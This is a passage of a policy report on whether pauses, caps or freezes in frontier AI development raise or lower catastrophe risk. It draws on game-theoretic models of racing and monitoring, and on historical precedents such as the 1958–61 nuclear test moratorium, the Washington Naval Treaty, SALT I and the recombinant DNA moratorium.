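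Jensen and colleagues first treat a developer as careful if it believes that safety takes a lot of work. Helping the careful developer is better if its rival thinks safety takes almost no work and only the winner's system can cause a disaster. If their beliefs differ only a little, helping the more careful one often lowers overall safety. If any developer's system can cause a disaster, which is closer to the situation in AI, even a large difference does not guarantee that helping the careful one is better.

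They also try a second definition, in which the careful developer believes a disaster would be twice as bad. In one of their examples, helping the less careful developer is safer at every value of θ, but under other assumptions, helping the careful one is safer when θ is high. When the careful developer gets cheap chips, its rival cuts back on safety to keep up, and the careful one may not add enough safety to compensate. When the less careful developer gets them, it is under less pressure, and its careful rival gives up little safety in response.

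A cap is a little like a subsidy to followers, since they can gain ground while the leader stands still. The result suggests that a small difference in care, such as the one between Anthropic's grade and OpenAI's, is a poor reason to oppose a cap. The difference between Anthropic and DeepSeek is a stronger reason, but not a conclusive one. Jensen and colleagues could not solve the model by hand, so they tested their claims by computer on many combinations of assumptions, and they describe them as robust observations, not proofs. In their model, developers also choose only once and can't drop out.

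### When only the leader slows down

The danger from a less careful follower is clearest when the leader slows down alone. Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety at half the leader's full-speed rate and keeps racing whatever the leader does. At full speed, the leader's own probability of causing a catastrophe is 75%. Capping its monthly risk cuts this to 65%, and restricting its researchers to older models cuts it to 68%, but both rules raise the risk for the world as a whole.

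| Leader's rule while the follower races | Global probability | Leader's systems first | Follower's systems first | Global, if danger outlasts the leader's finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| Only older models in research | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
| 25% of computing power for safety, taken from customers | 57% | 41% | 16% | 99% |
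| 5% for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |

The two harmful rules slow the leader late in development. In Gan's calibration, three quarters of the danger from developing at full speed comes in the second half of the capability scale, which a racing leader crosses in about three months. A risk ceiling prolongs this part, and the follower almost catches up during it with far less safety knowledge. The follower's share of the danger rises from 13% to 47%. A fixed limit on research spreads the delay over the whole period, which increases the danger from the follower but reduces the danger from the leader by much more.

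The harm also depends on whether the first country to finish can end the danger from both countries. Gan's main case assumes it can, perhaps through some defensive intervention. The last column shows the results if the follower's danger instead continues until it finishes too. A catastrophe is then almost certain with or without either rule, so the rules do no further harm and little good.

A mutual pause differs because the follower also stops. Neither country enters the dangerous stretch while both are learning, and a one-year pause lowers Gan's global probability from 80% to 27%. But the follower still learns more slowly. If the leader continues ordinary safety research for a year, its hazard at any given capability falls to 36% of what it would have been, and the follower's falls to 60%. Under a cap, a follower that reached the leader's level after a year would therefore run a system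 about 1.7 times as dangerous as the leader's. After two years the ratio would be 2.8, although both systems would be safer than before. Under a freeze, the follower would at least have a weaker system.

The half rate is an assumption. The safety index makes it plausible that the follower learns more slowly, but it can't confirm the figure because it grades practices rather than learning speed.

### Closing the safety gap as well

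An agreement could require the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. In Gan's model, if the follower matched the leader's safety knowledge throughout a mutual pause, the remaining probability of catastrophe would fall by 22% for a 12-month pause and 39% for a 24-month one. Gan suggests that the inspections needed to verify the pause could also verify the research, but checking that nobody trains a large model is probably easier than checking that safety researchers are doing useful work. A cap could also let a follower advance only once it met the leader's testing standards. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai would first have to publish a framework.

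Leaders could also share what they learn about safety. Gan examines this in a case where the follower is still dangerous after the leader finishes. If the leader pauses alone for a year, the global probability is 94%. It falls to 62% if the follower learns as fast as the leader normally does, and to 47% if the follower keeps its slower pace but also adopts half of the leader's safety progress. In a full-speed race, the same sharing lowers the probability only from 99% to 94%, because there is less safety knowledge to share and less time to use it. Sharing therefore works best alongside a pause. However, it could also lead developers to take more risks, through the risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues describe.

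The leading developer may not stay careful. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their systems approached danger thresholds, in some cases citing competitors' actions. Between 2024 and 2026, the same four gradually reversed their bans on military use. On plans for keeping very advanced AI under control, the area most relevant to a pause, Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D and everyone else an F.

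If competition caused these retreats, a cap that let rivals catch up could lower the leader's standards towards the followers', and the followers' current grades would understate the harm. But the companies loosened their rules when no pause was in place and the race was already close. Commercial opportunity, political pressure and growing confidence in their own methods could also explain the change, and the index was not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

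## Is restraint easier or harder to keep once rivals are level?

Level rivals may find it easier to hold back together because neither has to give up a lead, or harder because whichever breaks the agreement is ahead at once. Which effect is stronger depends mainly on how quickly each can see what the other is doing.

### A leader that waits

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. Each firm chooses a speed between 0, a complete pause, and 1, its maximum. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, below 1, and sets a safety threshold. Neither firm is in danger while the stronger firm's system is below the threshold. Above it, both face a hazard of disaster that rises with the distance. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit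 by α, and each unit of its rival's lowers it by a smaller amount, β.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, the follower goes at full speed while the leader waits for it to catch up, sometimes after racing a little further. Once the firms are level, both advance only as fast as safety research does. Lasting restraint becomes possible because the leader's wait closes the gap.

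The outcome depends on the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make endless racing from the threshold exactly as valuable as it is under the actual, rising one:

- below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and no equilibrium keeps them at the pace of safety research;
- between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria;
- above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

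With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, two level firms' profits grow at a rate of 1 if both race and 0.5 if both keep to the speed of safety research, so racing together benefits them only if the hazard is below 0.5. If its rival races anyway, a firm that slows to the speed of safety research cuts its growth rate by 1, so it won't slow down alone unless the hazard is above 1.

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with an effective hazard of 0.9, where both patterns are possible. The leader starts exactly at the threshold, 0.1 ahead of the follower. The table gives the leader's payoff per unit of its starting profit.

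| Leader's choice | If the follower holds back once level | If the follower always races |
|---|---|---|
| Race from the start | 0.345 | 0.345 |
| Keep to the speed of safety research until the follower draws level | 0.370 | 0.340 |

Against a rival that always races, the leader won't slow down, because slowing is worth 0.3396 to it and racing is worth 0.3448. Slowing would give it a short period of safety, but it would lose its lead. If the follower will hold back once it has caught up, waiting is worth about 7% more to the leader than racing, and by the same equations the follower gains about 36%. Both then prefer restraint, but the leader has to move first and gains less.

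In this example, a leader more than about 0.29 ahead would rather race forever than start waiting, because the follower would take too long to catch up. A freeze lets safety research advance, but afterwards the leader races through the safe range and reaches the threshold with the same gap as before. A cap closes the gap, because the follower draws level while the leader has to stand still anyway. This is the best argument that a narrower lead makes later restraint easier.

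But in the same example, level firms stop and wait only if their systems are within about 0.65 of the threshold. Beyond that distance, the wait is so long and the existing systems so dangerous that each firm would rather race. So a cap that brought rivals level long after safety research had fallen behind would not lead to restraint.

Pacing is an equilibrium over a wider range of hazards when safety research is faster or firms are more patient. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance from the threshold, firms could still settle into racing, the worse outcome, because each expects the other to race. This is possible even if safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can.

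### Hidden progress

In Fudenberg and Koh's basic model, each firm always sees its rival's capability. They then suppose that new systems stay private for a fixed time before release. A firm that has agreed to hold back can race in secret for that long before its rival reacts, and it keeps the lead it builds.

The effect of delay again depends on the hazard. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, firms do not hold back even when delays are very short. If it is above the upper cutoff, they can hold back however long the delay is. If it is between the two, they can hold back only up to a certain delay, provided the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff.

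Suppose the hazard in the earlier example is a constant 0.9 whenever the frontier is past the threshold. Continued restraint is then worth 0.4 to each of two level firms. Cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once, and its value rises towards 0.417 as the rival takes longer to notice. Cheating becomes the better choice when this delay passes about 0.61 units of time, when the cheating firm would lead by about 0.3.

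Firms may therefore gain from revealing progress they would normally keep private. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using outside evaluators, such as staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. This would work only if the findings reached rivals.

### Doubts about the rival

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve. Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and study why such an agreement is hard when a firm can't be sure its rival would stop.

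In this model, two level firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can't start again. If each sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, they always stop in time to avoid the worst outcome. The reasoning works backwards from the point where a firm would stop if its rival's technology stood still. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see it stop and have no reason to continue.

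That point can still be dangerously late, and a level rival can make it later. If each firm's market share depends on its relative capability, then with values from one of Fudenberg and Koh's charts, a firm whose rival was stuck at the starting point would stop after 1.9 units of time, having run a 44% chance of disaster. In one equilibrium, two level firms continue for about 3.5 units and run a 78% chance, because progress wins more market share from a close rival than from a distant one.

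When firms learn of a stop only after a delay, racing forever can also be an equilibrium. In an example with constant hazard, this happens if news takes more than 15 units of time on average to arrive. Fudenberg and Koh then add distrust by having each firm think its rival might be a type that never stops. In the same example, firms discount the future at 0.1 per unit of time, so we can treat one unit as a year. While anyone is advancing, the hazard is 1 a year, which is extremely dangerous. The table shows how confident a firm has to be that its rival is willing to stop.

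| Average time before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | Below this confidence, both race until disaster | Above this confidence, stopping first beats racing forever |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 7% | 30% |
| 2 years | 9% | 17% |
| 1 year | 11% | 11% |
| 6 months | 8% | 8% |
| 1 month | 5% | 5% |

Between the two figures, both outcomes are possible. Rational firms may stop together, or nobody may stop.

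Better monitoring can therefore make restraint harder before it makes it easier. If a firm is 10% confident in its rival, stopping together is possible when news of the rival's actions takes two years to arrive. When it takes one year, racing is the only outcome. When it takes six months, the firm does better by stopping first, and restraint is possible again.

This happens because firms can stop in two ways. They can agree to stop on the same date, but then each is tempted to carry on until it has seen the other stop. If the rival does stop, waiting for confirmation lowers a firm's payoff from 10 to about 5.5 when news takes two years to arrive, but only to about 8.1 when it takes six months, so faster news makes waiting more tempting. Alternatively, one firm can stop first and hope that the other follows. Faster news helps here because the other firm follows sooner.

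For an AI agreement, this is a warning against moderately good monitoring, at least among rivals that barely trust each other. However, the model assumes that stopping is permanent, while a pause is temporary. Fudenberg and Koh expect that if firms could resume, the threat of a new race could support an earlier stop but could also support longer races.

### The cost of watching a level rival

Gan treats monitoring as something countries must pay for. Before a pause, a leader and a follower agree on a level of inspection and share the cost. Each then decides whether to comply or to advance in secret. If inspectors find a secret programme in time, the other country restarts its research and the two race openly. If they don't, the secret programme succeeds.

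In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 from a pause that both keep, 3.2 from a successful breakout, 1.0 from an open race and 0.6 from waiting while its rival breaks out. Cheating and complying are worth the same when inspectors have a 32% chance of finding the programme in time. The monitoring needed, m, measured as the average number of findings a month while a programme is running, is therefore

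m = 0.383/w,

where w is the number of months the other country has to respond. Halving the time to respond doubles the monitoring required. The aim is only to make a breakout unattractive. At this level of monitoring, an attempt would still succeed 68% of the time.

The countries will also accept only limited monitoring. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than an open race, and monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 times m, so neither will accept m above 0.056. That level is enough only if the time to respond is at least 6.9 months. For the follower's breakout, Gan sets the response time equal to the catch-up time, which shrinks during a freeze. It falls to 6.9 months in month 18.9, and after that neither country would willingly accept enough monitoring.

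How long the pause can last depends heavily on the assumptions. If monitoring costs half as much, the pause can last until about month 32 of the planned 36. If it costs twice as much, the pause can't start. If restarting research takes two months, the pause can last only until month 10.9. If the follower matches the leader's safety research, the pause can last until month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to both sides. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so month 18.9 is not a forecast.

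Parity makes the problem harder. The table compares Gan's main case with rivals that are more alike.

| Rivals | Months to respond at the start | Monitoring needed, compared with the main case | Last month in which the pause holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower six months behind, relying mostly on diffusion | 12.0 | 1.0 times | 18.9 |
| Same lag, about half as much diffusion, more research of its own | 7.6 | 1.6 times | 2.5 |
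| Same lag, no diffusion, as much computing power as the leader | 4.4 | 2.7 times | Never |
| Level, and a 12-month lead would be decisive | 12.0 | 1.0 times | 12.4 |
| Level, and a 9-month lead would be decisive | 9.0 | 1.3 times | 5.7 |
| Level, and a 6-month lead would be decisive | 6.0 | 2.0 times | Never |

When two countries are level, one that cheats takes the lead on the first day. If any lead were decisive, no amount of monitoring would deter a breakout, so Gan has to assume that a lead matters only once it reaches a certain length. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could start with a follower that had as much computing power as the leader, but by Gan's formula it would hold for only about five months.

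The leading American laboratories have similar budgets and are close together, so they resemble the cases in the lower rows of the table. But a government could require inspections and fine them for cheating. The limit on what each side will accept voluntarily would then matter much less than it does between the United States and China.

A more dangerous race makes Gan's agreement more valuable, but it also makes it less believable that the leader would respond to cheating by racing. In the calibration, the probability of disaster is 80% for a race and 2.3% for a 36-month pause, so a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than race. The follower would know this, so no monitoring could deter it from cheating. After about six months, safety research would have made a race survivable enough for the threat to be believable, and the pause would hold until about month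 10. If the probability of disaster from racing at full speed were 25%, the threat would be believable from the start, but avoiding a race would be worth so little that the pause would fail almost immediately.

### Is a small lead worth racing for?

Both approaches assume that being ahead is valuable. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that racing has little to offer when rivals are level. They wrote after the release of DeepSeek's R1, which many American commentators took as a reason to race harder.

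Their first argument, about risk, compares the AI race to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner half a mile from the finish might as well run if the other is still at the start, but two runners on the starting line should agree to cancel the race. Similarly, a country far ahead in AI may reasonably expect to win, but one that is level with its rival has to take seriously the chance of being permanently dominated.

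Their second argument is that if AI progress speeds itself up, each extra step ahead is worth more than the one before. A country with a large lead then has good reason to extend it, but an extra step is worth least to countries that are level. Level countries can also cancel out each other's investment by matching it.

By contrast, effort is highest at a tie in Harris and Vickers's tug-of-war model. That model gives players no way to call the race off, an option Goldstein and Salib add. The momentum argument is weaker. If a small lead tends to grow by itself, getting one early is valuable even if it brings little at first. The reply that a rival can match the investment works only if the rival sees it in time. Goldstein and Salib recognise this problem and propose a joint American and Chinese laboratory, so that the two countries would need to be confident only that no one else had better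 models.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* In their model, two countries each choose once between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything. A country that races is more likely to win, but its victory carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. They conclude that when the countries are nearly level, each does better by racing whatever the other does, because the temptation to cut corners is strongest then.

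Their formulas are more favourable to level rivals than this conclusion suggests. Suppose the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about what winning requires. If the countries are level, both can keep a pause as long as a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Below that, both race. If one is ahead by as much as a racer gains from cutting safety, the follower pauses only if a catastrophe is at least 3.2 times as bad. The leader would gladly pause, but the follower would probably lose if it paused, so it races.

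Level countries may not keep a pause even when they can. Each would still race if it expected the other to, unless a catastrophe would be more than about 8.9 times as bad as winning would be good. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma because each side would rather hold back if the other does. Gan instead assumes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country prefers to advance whatever the other does, unless inspectors might catch it. Which dilemma governments see probably depends on how likely they think a catastrophe is.

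Gan's game also supports part of Goldstein and Salib's case. If the leader expects to gain 55% of the control over AI in an open race, rather than half, the pause holds only until month 10.8, because the follower has less to lose by cheating. If the leader expects 60%, the pause fails after about three months. An agreement is therefore easier to keep when rivals have equal prospects in a race, although equal computing power leaves less time to respond to a breakout. A cap would probably bring rivals closer in both prospects and computing power.

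### Why the models disagree

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* and Gan's game model different obstacles to restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's basic model, a leader slows down only if it chooses to, and the difficulty is that it loses its lead by waiting. Nobody can gain by cheating on a level rival, because the rival sees it immediately and can race at the same speed. In Gan's game, both countries stop on the same day and keep their relative positions, so the leader gives up nothing at the start. The difficulty is that either might advance in secret, and detecting this takes time and money.

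When Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before a rival's progress becomes visible, restraint between level firms breaks down if the delay is too long, which brings their result closer to Gan's. In Gan's model, cheaper monitoring makes agreements possible between more similar rivals. Both models therefore imply that level rivals can hold back if they can see each other's progress quickly and cheaply.

The models also differ on compute overhang. Fudenberg and Koh's firms have the same top speed at all times, so a secret programme is no faster after a long pause than after a short one, whereas in Gan's game a longer pause makes it faster. Fudenberg and Koh's more optimistic model is therefore a better guide to a short pause, or to one that also limits new chips, than to a long pause without such limits.

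The two models also differ in the benefit of being ahead. Fudenberg and Koh's firms earn a little more while they lead. Gan's countries lose their strategic position once a rival passes them, even though in the calibration the original leader would still finish first. If passing a rival for a few months brought only extra sales, cheating by a level rival would threaten the agreement much less. Companies competing for customers are closer to that case than governments worried about a war are.

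A cap would therefore need better monitoring than a freeze, and need it before the followers drew level. One proposal is to build the checks into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that if verification were nearly immediate, a country that broke an agreement could not build a large lead before others noticed, and would have to complete any decisive action extremely quickly, perhaps within hours.

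## What happened after earlier mutual pauses?

Governments have agreed several times to halt part of an arms race, and biologists once halted some of their own experiments. These cases can show whether the gap between rivals narrowed, whether they competed harder afterwards, and whether the party that was behind gained. But there are only four cases, and nobody knows what would have happened without the pauses.

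### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. In August President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year from October 31, when talks on a permanent ban would begin. All three countries hurried through more tests in September and October, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents. After early November none of the three tested for almost three years. The Soviet Union resumed on September 1, 1961, and the United States two weeks later.

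The Arms Control Association counts the tests year by year:

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 18 | 9 | 6 |
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 7 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 5 |
| 1959 and 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 0 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 2 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| 1964 to 1970, average | 45 | 16 | 0.4 |

Nuclear testing was clearly more intense after the 1958–61 moratorium. The two superpowers ran 244 tests in the 16 months after the Soviet Union resumed, more than in the 13 years up to the end of 1957. But testing was already growing fast before the pause. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain ran 55 tests in 1957, two thirds more than in 1956. They averaged 72 a year from 1958 to 1962, including the pause, and might well have run as many without it. The moratorium certainly concentrated the tests into a shorter period, but it is much less clear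 that it increased the total.

The American lead did narrow. In November 1961 Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told senior officials that the Soviet Union seemed to have caught up in some aspects of hydrogen bomb technology and had perhaps moved ahead, according to minutes in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe reached a similar conclusion that month, according to a document in an online archive run by ICAAD, a human rights organisation. For weapons weighing as little as 1,000 pounds, Soviet designs produced as much explosive power per pound as the Americans could expect from designs based on their own 1958 tests.

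The Soviet Union gained largely because it had prepared for the end of the pause. The moratorium banned explosions but not design work, and an intelligence official told the same meeting that Soviet designers had obviously worked hard since 1958. They had probably been organising the test series since the spring of 1961. American designers also kept working, but Seaborg wrote to President Kennedy that they had learned almost all they could from the 1958 data without new experiments.

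Meanwhile, the United States had let its test sites run down. The military test force at Eniwetok, its main Pacific site, shrank from 1,000 people to about 20 during 1959, according to *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985). In the summer of 1961, officials were still under orders to do nothing that the press might notice. The United States could test underground almost immediately because it had dug tunnels and holes in Nevada during the pause, but underground testing was slow and unsuitable for large bombs. It did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union did.

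Some of these witnesses had reasons to stress the damage. Ogle had directed tests for the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and Seaborg was arguing for a new test series. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, thought the United States could forgo atmospheric tests without endangering its security, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. By July 1963 the clearest Soviet lead was in bombs of 13 to 100 megatons. John McCone, the director of the CIA, considered this a real disadvantage for the United States, but he doubted that such bombs would be useful against protected missile sites and expected the United States to have three or four times as many missiles (McCone 1963, *Draft Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence McCone*). The follower therefore gained in one area without taking the lead overall.

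The pause probably did not cause the desire to test again. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed the pause throughout, and Soviet scientists and officers wanted to resume too. On July 26, 1961, Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, told Kennedy's disarmament adviser that his scientists needed test explosions for a 100-megaton bomb, according to Soviet notes reproduced in the University of Maryland's *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961). He decided to resume testing that month, during a crisis over Berlin. The American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience* reports that the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, was the only person to object openly, arguing that new tests would achieve little technically.

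A Soviet negotiator later said that his country resumed testing because it could not let the United States keep its lead. He had an interest in justifying the decision, but a freeze does give the side that is behind this reason to leave. Khrushchev also disliked inspections, partly because inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", as he wrote in his memoirs. An AI developer that is behind might resist inspection for the same reason.

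The moratorium did not bind France, which exploded its first bomb in February 1960 and three more by April 1961. The Soviet Union accused the Americans and British of dragging out the talks so that their ally could test. The pause among the leaders therefore gave a trailing country time to join them, although France had started its programme before the pause.

The 1963 treaty that followed banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The Soviet Union accepted it after the two sides failed to agree on inspections for a complete ban. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not end the competition. From 1964 to 1970 the three countries ran about 61 tests a year, slightly more than in 1957, and the United States ran nearly three times as many as the Soviet Union.

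### The Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 to 1936

The Washington Naval Treaty limited the battleship fleets of the five largest navies. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, none of the five could start building a battleship for ten years, and a later treaty extended the halt to the end of 1936. The limits held for about 14 years, much longer than the test moratorium.

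On paper, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 preserved the American lead over Japan at five to three. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, describes it as ending an unaffordable race at a point that favoured the US Navy. But the United States had a much larger economy than Japan and was building many more battleships when the talks began. Its lead would have grown without the treaty if it had been willing to pay for those ships, and compared with that outcome, the treaty helped Japan. *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), an American naval officer's assessment available from Teaching American History, noted that limits might save Japan from financial ruin. The United States also agreed not to strengthen its bases in the western Pacific, which made it harder to fight Japan there.

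Japanese naval leaders nevertheless objected to the restrictions, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. They compared their position with the parity that the United States and Britain had given each other, rather than with how they would have fared in an unlimited race.

Competition moved to types of ship that the treaty did not fully limit. It limited the size and guns of cruisers but not their number, and Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* notes that it did not limit the number of destroyers or submarines either. By the end of 1928 Japan had started 12 heavy cruisers and the United States eight, so Japan, the follower, led in that class. In 1929 Congress authorised 15 more. In 1930 a new treaty signed in London limited heavy cruisers to 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan, which restored an American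 lead.

The halt also pushed navies towards aircraft carriers. The treaty limited total carrier tonnage but let countries convert some unfinished battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Japan both did so, which gave their navies early experience with large carriers. By December 1941 Japan had about ten carriers of all sizes and the United States had eight. Here again the follower, Japan, did better in the newer technology than in the one the treaty had frozen.

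Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of the talks on a replacement. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, American and British leaders were not alarmed, because they were confident of winning any race that followed. The institute also cites the historian Stephen Pelz, who saw the talks' failure as the start of a naval race that ended at Pearl Harbor.

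Shipbuilding then became much faster and the ships much larger. In 1937 Japan started the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, well above the old limit of 35,000. In 1940 Congress authorised an expansion of the US fleet by about 70%. Japan would have badly lost a race decided by shipbuilding alone, which gave its leaders a reason to fight before the new American ships were ready.

The evidence suggests that the treaty long delayed the naval race of the late 1930s but did not cause it. That race followed Japan's invasion of Manchuria in 1931 and its war with China, and the treaty caused neither. It is also hard to see how an unlimited battleship race in the 1920s would have left Japan and the United States on better terms. However, the treaty's unequal ratio became a lasting grievance in the Japanese navy and gave opponents of cooperation a cause to rally around. Its limits also directed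 money into cruisers, and it was responsible for much of the competition in them.

### The freeze on missile launchers, 1972

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years while they negotiated a fuller treaty. The agreement was part of SALT I, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) describes it as a holding action.

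The Soviet Union overtook the United States in launchers before the freeze. The United States had stopped adding missiles in 1967, at 1,054 on land and 656 on submarines. The Nixon Foundation's *A Glimpse of Nixon's Strategic Arms Concerns* (2016) cites an American estimate that the Soviet Union had 900 land-based launchers in 1968. By 1972 it had 1,618 on land, plus 740 on submarines as counted under the freeze. That was 38% more launchers in total than the United States had, and some Soviet missiles could carry much heavier loads.

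The Federation of American Scientists' *SALT 1* describes two American advantages. The United States had developed MIRVs, sets of warheads on one missile that can each hit a different target, and it had more long-range bombers. The negotiators limited neither. An encyclopedia article, *SALT Treaties*, attributes the lack of limits on MIRVs to a delay in starting the talks from autumn 1968 to late 1969. During the delay, the United States successfully tested MIRVs, five years ahead of the Soviet Union, and after that it had little reason to give them up.

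During the freeze the number of American launchers stayed the same while the number of warheads grew several-fold. The United States put three warheads on each of 550 land-based missiles and about ten on each of 496 submarine missiles. By the late 1970s its 1,710 missiles could deliver about 7,000 separately aimed warheads.

The Soviet Union deployed its own MIRVs from the mid-1970s, and its large missiles became a great advantage. According to figures the two governments exchanged in 1990 for a later treaty, the Soviet Union had 6,612 warheads on 1,398 land-based missiles, and the United States had 2,450 on 1,000. The United States was still ahead in submarine warheads, and the totals, including bombers, were almost equal at a little over 10,000 each. The Soviet Union had been behind in warhead technology and caught up by adding it to launchers it already had. A compute overhang would help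 an AI developer in a similar way.

The United States had started to deploy MIRVs in 1970, two years before the agreement, so the freeze did not cause the competition in warheads. But once neither side could add launchers, putting more warheads on each missile was the obvious way to expand. After the freeze lapsed in 1977, both sides kept observing its limits while they negotiated, and there was no burst of building.

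SALT I limited hardware but not research, so it resembles a limit on chips more than a pause in AI research. Under a chip limit, developers would have a strong incentive to get more from each chip, and the one with better algorithms might lead for some years before its rival copied them.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974 to 1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Some feared that this technique, known as recombinant DNA, could create dangerous microbes. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to suspend certain experiments. The request covered work with animal tumour viruses and experiments that could make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs, according to Time's *Doomsday*. Despite protests, scientists universally observed the pause, according to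 the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

The 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with safety measures matched to the danger of each experiment. An advisory committee of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, met immediately afterwards, and the NIH issued formal guidelines in 1976.

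No laboratory is known to have gained or lost much from the recombinant DNA moratorium itself. It was short and covered only some experiments, and no laboratory had a clear lead that could shrink. Commercial competition continued during the moratorium, and Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974.

The common rules that replaced the pause had a larger effect on who won than the pause itself. By 1978 several teams were racing to make human insulin in bacteria. A Harvard team had to take its work to a high-security laboratory in England because American rules restricted experiments with human genes. Genentech, founded in 1976, avoided the strictest rules by building its insulin gene chemically from scratch, and it made insulin first. The NIH guidelines bound scientists with NIH money but did not legally bind private companies. Genentech's approach was also scientifically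 good, so the rules may only have widened its advantage.

The race for insulin grew out of a valuable new technique and would surely have happened without the moratorium. The parties also used the pause to write safety rules and then resumed work under them, which mostly did not happen with the arms agreements. This was easier than it would be in AI, because many of the experiments later turned out to be less dangerous than feared, and the scientists mainly wanted to publish, which required describing their methods openly.

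### How AI differs

In the three arms cases, competition moved to whatever the agreement did not restrict. Soviet designers prepared new bombs, navies built cruisers, and both superpowers added warheads. An agreement that stopped only large AI training runs would probably push developers towards cheaper ways to improve their models, such as better data, new algorithms and reinforcement learning on existing models.

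After three years without test explosions, American nuclear weapons laboratories had almost run out of useful work. AI researchers could get much further with small experiments than the bomb designers did, because they can run thousands of them on computers they already have. A pause that allowed these experiments would not preserve the original gap between competitors, and banning them would require far more intrusive inspection than counting battleships or missile silos.

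AI knowledge also spreads faster. The Soviet Union could learn something from spies and from the fallout of American tests, but it could not buy an American bomb and test it as often as it liked. A company can do roughly that with a rival's AI model while the rival sells access. The arms cases therefore probably understate how quickly followers would catch up under a cap.

The United States was at a disadvantage in 1961 because it had to rebuild a test organisation, whereas an AI company that kept its chips and staff could return to training within days or weeks. A leader that stayed ready would therefore be less exposed than the United States was. But a rival that broke the agreement could also move quickly, leaving the others much less time to respond than the four years Japan took to complete the *Yamato*.

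The arms agreements bound governments, while private companies do most AI development. A government could police its own companies, whereas neither superpower could police the other. Companies also have less to fear from falling behind than the Soviet Union or Japan had. However, new firms can enter the field or move to a country outside the agreement, and Genentech's success shows how much a firm can gain from working outside rules that bind its rivals.

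The financial incentives differ too. In 1922 all five governments stood to save large sums by halting, and taxpayers supported the halt for that reason. AI companies expect to earn money from their research, so a long pause would cost them future profits, and investors might press for it to end. A pause that let companies keep selling existing models would ease that pressure.

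## When does the harm from a narrower lead outweigh the time gained?

Safety research during a pause lowers the hazard at every later stage, but a closer race afterwards may raise it. If each effect multiplies the hazard by some factor, the pause raises risk when the product of the two factors is greater than 1.

### The break-even test

In Gan's calibration, each month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of the remaining later hazard (a safety yield of 0.086 a month). A year of research therefore cuts that hazard to 36% of its original level, and a closer race would have to make development about 2.8 times as dangerous to cancel the gain. Two years of research cuts the hazard to 13%, and the race would have to make development 7.9 times as dangerous.

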